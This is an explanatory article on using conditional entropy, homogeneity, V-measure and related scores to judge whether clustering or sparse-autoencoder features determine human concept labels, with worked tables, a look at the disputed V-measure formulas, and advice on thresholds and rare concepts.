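# Conditional entropy and homogeneity as scores of whether unsupervised features determine human concepts

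## The question the scores answer

Conditional entropy and homogeneity compare two ways of grouping the same inputs. The first grouping comes from an algorithm that learns without labels, such as a clustering algorithm. The second comes from people, who have labeled each photograph as a dog or a cat, for example, or each slice of a recording as a particular speech sound. The scores measure how much uncertainty about the human label remains when you know only which of the algorithm's groups an input belongs to.

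Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed homogeneity for judging clusterings of documents and of pitch accents in speech. Database researchers call the same ratio the "fraction of information", and speech researchers call it "phone-normalised mutual information". *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) applies it to the discrete tokens into which the Mimi model turns speech. People who study the insides of neural networks also have reason to want such a score, because their methods find thousands of unlabelled features.

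### Features without labels

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as one of the many numbers that represent an input, and a concept as a quality that an input has or lacks. A feature is unsupervised when it is learned without anyone specifying which concepts to look for.

K-means clustering is the simplest example. An analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for the division of the data that minimizes the total squared distance between the points and their cluster means (*Unsupervised Spoken Term Discovery on Untranscribed Speech*, 2020). Each point belongs only to the cluster with the nearest mean. The points can be anything with coordinates. If they are the vectors that a neural network computes for images or moments of speech, the clusters show which inputs the network treats as similar.

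A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the internal activations of a model that has already finished training. Take the vector *x* of activations that a language model produces at one layer for one token, roughly a word. An encoder maps *x* to a longer code *z* in which most entries are zero, a decoder rebuilds *x* from *z*, and training adjusts both until the rebuilt vector comes close to the original. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write out,

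$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here the *W*s and *b*s are the weights set by training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes high activity in the code, and λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and it is active on an input when its value is above zero. Peng and colleagues mention that early work on a small language model reported a latent for Arabic text and another for citations in scientific papers.

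K-means puts each input into one group. In an SAE, several latents are usually active on the same input, so a rule is needed to assign the input to one group, such as choosing the latent with the highest value. The group an input is assigned to is its unit, K.

### Concept labels

The scores compare features with a concept label, C, which is the category that an annotator gives to an input. In speech, the label may be the phone, or elementary sound, uttered in a given frame of the recording. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use attributes of birds, such as whether the belly is striped or solid.

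Hand labelling is expensive, and no one collection carries every kind of label. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) wanted labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures on the same images, so they used classifiers trained on human annotations. They argue that the classifiers' errors are small compared with how loosely the concepts fit the features. That may well be true of their classifiers, but anyone who uses the method with others has to check it again, because if a classifier labels a dog as a cat, a pure unit looks mixed. Language models can label text in a similar way. Peng and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model marks whether passages contain a concept.

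The labels also limit what an evaluation can find. Peng and colleagues list a latent that picks out the Byzantine Empire. Such a latent may get no credit on texts labeled only for sentiment, even if it does this cleanly.

### The table, and the doubt left in it

Everything that follows starts from a contingency table, with a row for each concept label, a column for each unit, and in each cell the number of inputs that have that label and fall in that unit. Take eight photographs, four of dogs and four of cats, which some algorithm has sorted into three units:

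| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. A coin that comes up heads three times in four has less uncertainty, 0.81 bits, because a bet on heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has none. The general formula is $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, where *p(c)* is the share of inputs with label *c*. Half the photographs show dogs, so the species in a randomly drawn photograph is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, and H(C) is 1 bit.

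For conditional entropy, the experiment to imagine is the one that *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) gives for this whole family of measures: pick one element at random and record both of its labels. Now suppose that a player learns the unit first and has to guess the species. If the photograph is in unit 1 it shows a dog, and in unit 2 a cat, with no doubt either way. In unit 3 the player is back to tossing a coin. Half of the photographs are in unit 3, so the doubt that remains is half a bit on average:

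$$H(C|K) = \sum_k p(k)\,H(C|K{=}k) = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5$$

The units have removed half of the original uncertainty, which is to say that their homogeneity, 1 − H(C|K)/H(C), is 0.5.

The uncertainty that remains once an item's unit is known never exceeds H(C) when averaged over all the units, with each weighted by its size. It can exceed H(C) within a single unit. In a collection with three cats to every dog, the uncertainty about whether an item is a cat or a dog is 0.81 bits, but in a unit that is half dogs it is 1 bit, so learning an item's unit can occasionally make the guess harder.

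### What "determine" means

A unit assignment determines the concept when any two inputs in the same unit have the same label. In database theory, this is called a functional dependency. *Learning Functional Dependencies with Sparse Regression* (2019) defines it for a data table, where X determines Y if all rows with the same value of X also have the same value of Y. In the table above, units 1 and 2 each contain one species but unit 3 contains more than one, so the units do not determine the species.

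This condition holds exactly when H(C|K) = 0. H(C|K) is a weighted average of the units' entropies, none of which can be negative, so it is zero only if every non-empty unit has zero entropy, meaning all its items share one label. At the other extreme, H(C|K) equals H(C) when every unit has the same mix of labels as the whole collection, so knowing an item's unit gives no information about its label.

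Real data rarely satisfy the strict condition. In *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies*, Mandros, Boley and Vreeken (2017) therefore measure the share of uncertainty removed, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for an exact function. They object to letting a fixed fraction of cases break the rule, because nobody knows how to set the fraction and the answer is still a yes or a no, which doesn't show how far the dependence is from exact.

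One variable can determine another without the reverse being true. Suppose the eight photographs show two beagles, two poodles, two Siamese cats and two Persian cats. Breed determines species, because knowing that an animal is a beagle tells you it is a dog, so H(species|breed) is 0. Species does not determine breed, because a dog could be a beagle or a poodle, and H(breed|species) is 1 bit. Mandros and colleagues give the practical example of anonymising a dataset, where nobody should be able to reconstruct a private attribute from the public ones, but the reverse does not matter.

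For learned features, these scores measure how well the units determine the concept. An SAE with one latent for beagles and another for poodles has no latent for dogs, but an observer who knows which of the two is active knows that the animal is a dog. Clusters that separate only dogs from cats would not determine breed labels. Exchanging C and K therefore changes the question, and an evaluator has to decide which is which before computing anything. "Determine" here describes a regularity in one set of inputs and does not imply causation.

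### Why the numbers on the units must not count

Concept labels have names, but units have only index numbers, which training assigns arbitrarily. Paulo and Belrose (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and rearranging the columns of its decoder to match, produces an SAE that computes the same function and has the same features in a different order. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) points out that a division into *q* groups can be numbered in *q*! ways, which is 6 for the three units above and 3,628,800 for ten.

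Separate training runs can produce this shuffling on their own. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, note that two runs from different random starting points may arrive at the same set of features under different indices. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that under ideal conditions two TopK SAEs with the same training data must learn the same features, but only up to their order and scale.

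In practice, the features themselves also differ between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs of about 16,000 latents on the much smaller GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The two groups tested for shared features somewhat differently, but SAE size probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose also saw the overlap fall as they added latents. A score that ignores numbering removes only the differences due to numbering. It can and should still differ between runs that divide the data differently.

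In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) try to remove the arbitrariness by training SAEs whose latents have a strict order. This helps when comparing one SAE with another but does little for a comparison with human labels, because nothing in such an order would put the latent for dogs where an annotator happened to list "dog".

### Matching first, or a quantity that needs no matching

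Gagolewski (2022), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, gives a small example of what goes wrong when a score depends on which number labels each group. Nine points have the true labels 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, and an algorithm returns 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Ordinary accuracy, the share of positions where the two lists agree, is zero, even though the groups are identical, with 3 written for 1, 1 for 2 and 2 for 3.

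One remedy is to assign labels to units before scoring. The crudest method, purity, gives each unit its most common label and counts the inputs that fit, but two units may then get the same label while another label gets none. A stricter method pairs units and labels one to one to maximise agreement, which the Hungarian algorithm can do in time that grows with the cube of their number. One-to-one pairing suits SAEs poorly because, with 65,000 latents and a hundred concepts, it leaves nearly every latent unpaired.

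Evaluations of SAEs therefore tend to start from the concept and look for its latents. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues pick the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on that latent alone. They repeat this with the top two and top five latents. Klotz and colleagues choose the latent with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because a concept may be spread over several latents (feature splitting), they also build coalitions, adding one latent at a time to cover cases the earlier ones missed, until F1 stops improving.

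Any such score depends on the translation as well as the features, and it can miss whatever the translation leaves out. Rosenberg and Hirschberg illustrate the second problem with two pairs of clusterings. In the first pair, every cluster has five items, three of them from its main class. The other two items come from two different classes in the worse clustering and from the same class in the better one. F1 and purity are 0.6 for both clusterings because neither measure depends on how the items outside the main class are distributed. Conditional entropy uses the full distribution of classes in each cluster, and it falls from 1.37 bits in the worse clustering to 0.97 in the better one. In the second pair, the clusterings differ only in the small clusters that are not matched to any class. These clusters are mixed in one clustering and pure in the other, but F1 is 0.5 for both.

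Conditional entropy can be computed without first matching units to labels. It is a sum over the cells of the table, and each term depends only on the cell's count and its column total. Renumbering the units reorders the columns and renumbering the labels reorders the rows, so the sum stays the same. This property is called label-permutation invariance. Gagolewski's nine points therefore score 0 bits with no search for a pairing. The documentation page for `sklearn.metrics.v_measure_score`, in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes the same invariance for its own implementation. The property also provides a simple test for any evaluation script. If shuffling the unit numbers changes the result by more than rounding error, the script may have a bug.

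The drawback is that the scores don't show which unit matches which concept. Nobody can tell from "0.5 bits" that unit 1 is the one with the dogs, or that unit 3 is the one that failed. An analyst can read the table column by column to find out, but that is an extra step, and some work needs the pairing from the start. To steer a model towards a concept by raising the value of a latent, someone must first know which latent to raise. Klotz and colleagues also need the pairing for their second test, which compares images that differ in a single attribute, such as a striped belly instead of a solid one, and checks whether the latents matched to that attribute switch on or off as they should.

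## Computing the score and choosing the normaliser

### From the table to the score

Suppose an algorithm sorts 80 images, 40 of cats and 40 of dogs, into two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Dog | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The two labels are equally common, so H(C) is 1 bit. We compute H(C|K) one column at a time. In unit 1, three images in four show a cat, so the surprise is −log₂(0.75) = 0.415 bits for a cat and −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits for a dog. The average surprise in unit 1 is therefore 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. Unit 2 has the proportions reversed and the same average, so H(C|K) is 0.811 bits.

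For a table of any size, let $a_{ck}$ be the count for label *c* in unit *k*, $a_k$ the total of that unit's column and *N* the number of inputs. Then

$$H(C|K) = -\sum_k \sum_c \frac{a_{ck}}{N}\,\log_2 \frac{a_{ck}}{a_k}$$

Empty cells add nothing to the sum, but a script has to skip them because the logarithm of zero does not exist.

Homogeneity is 1 − 0.811/1 = 0.189. Completeness is the same calculation with rows and columns swapped, and since this table is symmetric, it is also 0.189. V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, so it is 0.189 too.

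The bits can be read as the length of a message. Sending someone the 80 labels takes 80 bits, one for each image. If the recipient already has the unit numbers, an ideal code needs about 65 bits on average, 15 fewer. With natural logarithms, H(C|K) is 0.562 and H(C) is 0.693. Their ratio is the same as in bits, so homogeneity, unlike raw conditional entropy, can be reported without a unit of measurement.

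### Purity and the best guess

The formula for purity, which counts the inputs that carry their unit's most common label, is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_c a_{ck}$$

In the table above, it is (30 + 30)/80 = 0.75. Guessing each unit's majority label is therefore correct three times in four, but knowing the unit removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty about the label.

Part of the gap comes from where the two scales start. A player who ignores the units and always says "cat" already wins half the time, so useless units have a purity of 0.5 here and a homogeneity of 0. The rest comes from the shape of the entropy curve, which is nearly flat around an even mix and steep near certainty. With two equally common labels and the same majority share in every unit, the scores compare as follows:

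| Purity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Going from an even mix to three in four removes 0.19 bits. Going from there to pure units removes the other 0.81.

Purity also doesn't determine homogeneity. The eight photographs of the previous section, sorted into one unit of dogs, one of cats and one mixed unit, have the same purity as the 80-image table, 6/8 or 0.75, but a homogeneity of 0.5. The homogeneity differs because the player guesses wrong only in the mixed unit and can be certain in the other two, while in the table the wrong guesses are spread evenly over both units and the player can never be certain.

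Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the exact limit. Let *e* be the error rate of the best guess, which is 1 − purity, let *m* be the number of labels, and let *h(e)* be the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability *e*. Then

$$H(C|K) \le h(e) + e\,\log_2(m-1)$$

To see why, imagine that the player learns the true label in two stages. The first stage reveals whether the guess was right, which provides at most *h(e)* bits. If it was right, the player already knows the label. If it was wrong, which happens a fraction *e* of the time, *m* − 1 labels remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(*m* − 1) bits.

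With two labels the last term vanishes, so at an error rate of 0.25 the upper bound on H(C|K) is *h*(0.25) = 0.811 bits. The 80-image table reaches this bound. H(C|K) is also at least 2*e*, which is 0.5 bits here, because the curve *h(e)* lies above the straight line joining its values at *e* = 0 and *e* = 0.5. The eight photographs reach this lower bound. At a purity of 0.75 with two equally common labels, homogeneity can therefore lie anywhere between 0.189 and 0.5.

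An evaluator can also use the inequality to get a lower bound on the error rate from a conditional entropy. Since *h(e)* never exceeds 1, the error rate is at least (H(C|K) − 1)/log₂(*m* − 1) when there are more than two labels. For example, if H(C|K) is 3 bits for a concept with 100 labels, any rule that predicts the label from the unit alone is wrong at least 30% of the time.

### What to divide by

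Rare concepts make both purity and raw conditional entropy look good, even when the units carry no information about the concept. If one image in a hundred shows a fox and the label is "fox" or "no fox", any set of units has a purity of at least 0.99, and H(C|K) cannot exceed the entropy of the label itself, H(C), which is about 0.081 bits.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg had a similar difficulty comparing two tasks. They clustered 1,884 news documents that annotators had sorted into 12 topics, and accented words that annotators had sorted into five types of pitch accent. H(C) is about 3.3 bits for the topics, calculated from the shares they list, and at most 2.32 bits for the five accent types. If 2 bits of uncertainty remained in each task, the clusters would have removed 39% of the uncertainty about the topics but at most 14% about the accents. Rosenberg and Hirschberg therefore divided the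 remaining uncertainty by H(C), the most that any clustering could remove.

An older measure, credited to Zhao and Karypis, divides the conditional entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels rather than by the entropy of the labels. The two divisors are equal when all labels are equally common. But in a collection with three cats to every dog, units that give no information about the label score 0.81 instead of 1, as if they had removed about a fifth of the uncertainty.

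If the inputs and labels stay fixed, H(C) is constant, so conditional entropy in bits ranks competing sets of units in the same order as homogeneity does.

The other divisors are easiest to compare in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the unit removes from the uncertainty about the label: I(C;K) = H(C) − H(C|K). It takes the same number of bits to learn both label and unit whichever comes first, so H(C,K), the entropy of the pair, obeys

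$$H(C,K) = H(K) + H(C|K) = H(C) + H(K|C)$$

It follows that H(C) − H(C|K) = H(K) − H(K|C). The label removes as many bits of doubt about the unit as the unit removes about the label. Homogeneity and completeness thus have the same numerator:

$$\text{homogeneity} = \frac{I(C;K)}{H(C)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{I(C;K)}{H(K)}$$

Statisticians call the first of these ratios Theil's uncertainty coefficient. Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), used in speech research, is homogeneity with phones as the classes. It is defined as I(*y*;*z*)/H(*y*), where *y* is the phone in a frame of speech and *z* is the frame's cluster.

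V-measure with equal weights is the harmonic mean of *h*, now short for homogeneity, and *c*, short for completeness. Putting in the two ratios gives

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c} = \frac{2\,I^2/\big(H(C)H(K)\big)}{I\,\big(H(C)+H(K)\big)/\big(H(C)H(K)\big)} = \frac{I(C;K)}{\tfrac12\big(H(C)+H(K)\big)}$$

V-measure is therefore mutual information divided by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also define a version with weight β, $V_\beta = (1+\beta)hc/(\beta h + c)$. The same substitution gives $(1+\beta)\,I/(H(C)+\beta H(K))$, which equals homogeneity at β = 0 and approaches completeness as β grows.

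The mutual information I can also be divided by the joint entropy H(C,K). Since H(C,K) = H(C) + H(K) − I, this ratio equals V/(2 − V), where V is the V-measure, so it never exceeds V and always ranks results in the same order. The score 1 − H(C|K)/H(C,K) looks almost the same but behaves quite differently, and it is central to the dispute described below.

| Score | Formula | 80 images | 8 photographs |
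|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | H(C\|K) | 0.811 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Homogeneity, Theil's coefficient, PNMI | I/H(C) | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | I/H(K) | 0.189 | 0.333 |
| V-measure | 2I/(H(C)+H(K)) | 0.189 | 0.4 |
| Mutual information over joint entropy | I/H(C,K) | 0.104 | 0.25 |
| One minus conditional over joint entropy | 1 − H(C\|K)/H(C,K) | 0.552 | 0.75 |
| Purity | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |

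Most of the differences between the scores disappear on the 80 images because H(C) and H(K) are both 1 bit. The scores differ more on the photographs, where H(K) is 1.5 bits.

Homogeneity measures whether the units determine the concept. Completeness measures the reverse, whether the concept determines the units, so the SAE with separate latents for beagles and poodles scores lower on it. V-measure combines the two, which suits someone who wants the clusters to reproduce the annotators' categories. It also offsets part of the increase in homogeneity that comes from finer units.

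Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, give the second question even more weight. They add H(K|C) to H(C|K) and divide the sum by H(C), so a perfect solution scores 0 and putting everything in one unit scores 1. They did not divide by H(K) because the one-unit solution would then have no fixed score. On their scale the 80-image table scores 1.62, worse than not sorting the images at all, because the units remove 0.189 bits of uncertainty about the animal but add 0.811 bits that the animal does not explain. This comparison is irrelevant to an evaluator who wants to know what can be inferred from the units.

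According to the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.homogeneity_score*, swapping the true and predicted labels returns completeness instead of homogeneity. For the eight photographs, this would give 0.333 instead of 0.5. V-measure is the same in either order, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

"Normalised mutual information" is an even vaguer term. kno10 (2017), in *NMI and AMI use inconsistent definitions of mutual information*, pointed out that scikit-learn used the geometric mean of the two entropies to normalise this score but the larger entropy for adjusted mutual information, the version corrected for chance. A participant in the discussion then noticed that V-measure uses neither. The copy of the library's code on GitVerse has four options: the smaller entropy, the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the larger entropy. On the photographs, they give scores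 of 0.5, 0.408, 0.4 and 0.333. When the units have more entropy than the labels, as usually happens with thousands of latents and a few concepts, dividing by the smaller entropy gives homogeneity and dividing by the larger gives completeness.

### The dispute over the 2007 formulas

Two versions of the V-measure paper give different formulas. In a draft on a Columbia University website, Rosenberg and Hirschberg divide both conditional entropies by the joint entropy H(C,K). They acknowledge that H(C) is the tighter bound but reject it because it makes the measure behave in "unintuitive, and undesirable ways", though they give no example. In the published version, they divide H(C|K) by H(C) and H(K|C) by H(K).

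In *Fuzzy V-Measure* (2014), Utt, Springorum and colleagues extended the score to items that belong to several classes at once. Their poster presents the original V-measure with joint entropies as the divisors. According to Lightrun's *Incorrect calculations of homogeneity, completeness and v-measure*, a copy of a bug report to scikit-learn, Utt and colleagues say in a footnote to their paper that the published formulas are typos and that Rosenberg confirmed this personally. The person who filed the report concluded that scikit-learn was computing all three scores wrongly.

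The published paper contains enough numbers to check. Its "solution A" and "solution B" are the first pair of clusterings from the previous section. Both have three clusters of five items, and the two stray items in each cluster come from different classes in A and from the same class in B. With three equally large classes, H(C) is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. In solution A, H(C|K) is 1.371 and H(K) equals H(C), so H(C,K) = H(C|K) + H(K) = 2.956. In solution B, H(C|K) is 0.971. In each solution, homogeneity, completeness and V-measure are equal by symmetry.

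| | Printed V-measure | Dividing by H(C) and H(K) | Dividing by H(C,K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.135 | 1 − 1.371/1.585 = 0.135 | 1 − 1.371/2.956 = 0.536 |
| Solution B | 0.387 | 1 − 0.971/1.585 = 0.387 | 1 − 0.971/2.556 = 0.620 |

The paper's printed scores use the single entropies as divisors. A commenter on the bug report reached the same conclusion by recomputing the paper's examples. The commenter had earlier found hardly any difference between the two versions on data with a score above 0.98, because both are close to 1 when H(C|K) is close to zero.

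A typing error is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the published text. Rosenberg and Hirschberg rewrote the argument along with the formula, naming H(C) as the largest possible reduction, and they use the same two ratios again when they discuss the pitch accents. However, the published formula still sets homogeneity to 1 "if H(C,K) = 0", a condition that fits the draft's divisor but not the new one. This looks like an incomplete revision, and it may have contributed to the belief that something was wrong with the formulas. Whatever Rosenberg told Utt and colleagues, the published results are based on H(C) and H(K).

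The choice would matter even if the history were different. Because H(C,K) − H(C|K) = H(K), the draft's homogeneity simplifies to H(K)/H(C,K). If the units have nothing to do with the concept, the joint entropy is the sum of the two separate ones, and the score becomes

$$1 - \frac{H(C|K)}{H(C,K)} = \frac{H(K)}{H(C)+H(K)}$$

This is zero only if there is one unit. Suppose the 80 images fall into two units of 20 cats and 20 dogs each. Homogeneity is 0, as it should be, but the joint version gives 0.5. With eight units of five cats and five dogs each, H(K) is 3 bits and the joint version gives 0.75. The original two units, which carry information about the animal, score only 0.552. In a larger collection, 1,024 completely uninformative units of equal size would score 10/11, or 0.91.

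An evaluation that used this version would give higher scores to SAEs that spread inputs widely over their latents, even if the latents were unrelated to the labels. Mutual information divided by the joint entropy, I/H(C,K), avoids this problem because it is zero for units unrelated to the labels. People may describe either score as "normalised by the joint entropy", so a methods section should give the formula.

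### The problem of matching

Solutions A and B were not made for checking formulas. Rosenberg and Hirschberg built them to illustrate what they call, following Meila, the "problem of matching", the blindness of matched scores to whatever falls outside the pairing. F1, which they call the F-measure, is 0.6 for both, while V-measure rises from 0.135 to 0.387. (The caption of their figure exchanges the F-measures of this pair and the next one. The main text has them right.)

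Fano's inequality shows what information the F-measure misses. The best guess is wrong 40% of the time in both solutions, so with three classes the maximum conditional entropy is *h*(0.4) + 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 1.371 bits. Solution A reaches this maximum because a wrong guess leaves two equally likely classes. In solution B a wrong guess leaves only one possible class, which removes the last term and lowers the conditional entropy by 0.4 bits.

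V-measure is 0.30 for solution C and 0.41 for solution D, which differ only in their unmatched clusters. Both have an F-measure of 0.5. The following arrangement of 21 items reproduces these values. Three large clusters each hold three items of one class and two of another, and the remaining six items form three mixed pairs in C and six single-item clusters in D. In this arrangement, homogeneity rises from 0.38 in C to 0.56 in D and completeness rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so the improvement does not come only from having smaller clusters.

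Four hand-made examples could be exceptional, so Rosenberg and Hirschberg also ran a systematic test. They used a method of Dom's to generate artificial tables with five classes, varying the number of good clusters, the number of useless ones and the amount of error. They then checked how often each of nine measures moved in the required direction. One requirement was that the score should get worse when more of the clusters containing misplaced items are "noise", meaning clusters that draw equally on every class. V-measure always met this requirement, while the F-measure and the Rand index never did. The Rand index counts pairs of items and needs no matching, so avoiding a matching is not enough to meet the requirement.

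Only three of the nine measures passed all seven requirements, and all three are based on conditional entropy. One of them is the sum H(C|K) + H(K|C), known as variation of information. The test is therefore evidence for using conditional-entropy measures rather than matched scores, but not for choosing V-measure over other conditional-entropy measures.

### When an entropy is zero

If every input has the same label, H(C) is 0 and homogeneity is undefined because its formula divides 0 by 0. Rosenberg and Hirschberg set it to 1 in that case, because no cluster can mix classes when there is only one. This convention is harmless for a single clustering but misleading in an average over many concepts. For example, if a test set contains no images of foxes, the concept "fox" adds a perfect score to the average whatever the features are. Leaving such concepts out and reporting how many there were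 avoids this problem.

A program should test for H(C) = 0, not H(C,K) = 0 as in the published formula. With one label and two units, H(C) is zero but H(C,K) is above zero, so code that follows the published formula divides by zero. The published formulas for H(C) and H(K) also have a lowercase *n* where they should have *N*, the number of data points.

H(K) is 0 when all inputs end up in one unit. This can happen with an SAE if the rule assigns each input to its largest latent and one latent is strongly active on every input. Completeness is then 1 by the same convention. If there are at least two labels, homogeneity and V-measure are both 0. If there is only one label, all three scores are 1. When both entropies are positive but label and unit are independent, homogeneity and completeness are both 0, so their harmonic mean is again 0/0. Reichart and Rappoport set V-measure to 0 in this case,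 which agrees with the mutual-information formula.

An H(C) just above zero causes more trouble in practice than an H(C) of exactly zero, because no convention covers it. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs has the concept, so that H(C) is 0.0114 bits. Homogeneity is 0.09 if that input lands in a unit of 500 inputs, 0.59 if it lands in a unit of 10, and 1 if it has a unit to itself. Because a single input can change the score this much, any homogeneity reported for a rare concept should come with the number of positive examples.

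## Turning feature activations into units that can be scored

Homogeneity needs exactly one unit for every input, but an SAE usually activates many latents at once. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on small patches of images. In their standard version, an average patch had 379 active latents, each with its own value. An evaluator has to reduce these activations to one unit or find a substitute for the unit. The different ways of doing this measure different things, and some measure almost nothing.

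### One latent against one concept

The simplest option uses a single latent and a single concept. The latent is either active or inactive on an input, which gives two units, and the concept is either present or absent, which gives two labels. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept and that the latent has a precision and a recall of 50%. It is then active on 100 inputs, and 50 of them contain the concept:

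| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

H(C) is 0.0808 bits. The active column is an even mix, so its entropy is 1 bit. In the inactive column, 50 inputs in 9,900 contain the concept, which gives 0.0458 bits. Therefore

$$H(C|K) = 0.01 \cdot 1 + 0.99 \cdot 0.0458 = 0.0553, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{0.0553}{0.0808} \approx 0.32$$

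Measured by accuracy, this latent is no more useful than always answering "absent". Answering "present" only when the latent is active produces 50 misses and 50 false alarms, while always answering "absent" produces 100 misses. Both methods make 100 mistakes and are right 99% of the time, even though an active latent raises the probability of the concept from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

Homogeneity also treats the two kinds of mistake differently from F1. With the same rare concept, other detectors score as follows:

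| Precision | Recall | F1 | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The second and third detectors have the same F1 but very different homogeneity. Without any latent, it takes about 808 bits to specify which of the 10,000 inputs contain the concept. The detector with full recall is active on 200 inputs, half of which contain the concept, and specifying which half takes 200 bits. The detector with full precision misses 50 cases among the 9,950 inputs on which it is inactive, and specifying those takes about 454 bits. For a rare concept, then, misses lower homogeneity much more than false alarms do. An evaluator who cares more about false alarms, for example because people will read the examples on which a latent is active, should report precision as well.

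Renumbering the units doesn't change homogeneity, so a latent that is active on everything except foxes scores a perfect 1 for "fox". The score correctly reflects the information the latent carries about foxes, but few people would call it a fox latent. The table shows whether the latent is active on foxes or on everything else.

### Where to set the threshold

Counting a latent as active whenever its value is above zero discards the size of the value. Klotz and colleagues do this on purpose. They regard a latent that separates two concepts only by its magnitude as insufficiently disentangled, so they want a latent with low values for wolves and high values for dogs to score lower.

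A zero activation also means different things in different SAEs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that in a ReLU SAE, whether a latent is active does not depend on the other latents. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive value is still set to zero if enough other latents have larger values. A dog latent can therefore be zero on a picture of a dog because the picture also contains many other things.

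The number of latents that an SAE allows to be active has a similar effect to a threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found, using artificial data with known features, that this number governs a trade-off between precision and recall. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, measured precision on real images. For each latent, they computed the share of the images activating it that came from the most common class among them. In TopK SAEs trained on embeddings from the image model CLIP, the average share fell from 0.22 to 0.15 to 0.10 as the number of latents kept per image rose from 32 to 64 to 128.

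When Jacquier and colleagues weighted the images by activation strength, the first of these figures rose from 0.22 to 0.29, so strong activations were purer than weak ones. Raising the threshold can therefore increase purity, but it can also lower homogeneity. For example, if a higher threshold gave the latent in the worked example the same 100% precision and 20% recall as the last detector in the table above, its homogeneity would fall from 0.32 to 0.17. Anyone who tunes the threshold to the labels should choose it on one set of inputs and compute the score on another.

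A latent that is never active puts every input in the same unit and has a homogeneity of 0. Jacquier and colleagues average their purity scores over active latents only and count the dead ones separately. Evaluators who average homogeneity over latents should state which latents they included.

### One latent against many classes

Many datasets give each input one of a large number of classes, and it seems natural to use that label as it stands. For a single latent this goes badly wrong. Take 1,000 equally common classes and a latent that is active on every image of one class and on no others. H(C) is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The class settles whether the latent is active, so H(K|C) is zero and the mutual information equals H(K):

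$$I(C;K) = H(K) = -0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 = 0.0114 \text{ bits}$$

The homogeneity of this perfect detector is 0.0114/9.97, or about 0.001, because on 999 images in 1,000 it rules out only one class and leaves 999 possible.

An on/off latent can remove at most 1 bit, so no latent can score above 0.10 here. A latent reaches that maximum only if it is active on exactly 500 of the classes. Such a latent would score almost 90 times higher than the perfect detector, so an evaluator who used this score to find specific features would get the least specific ones.

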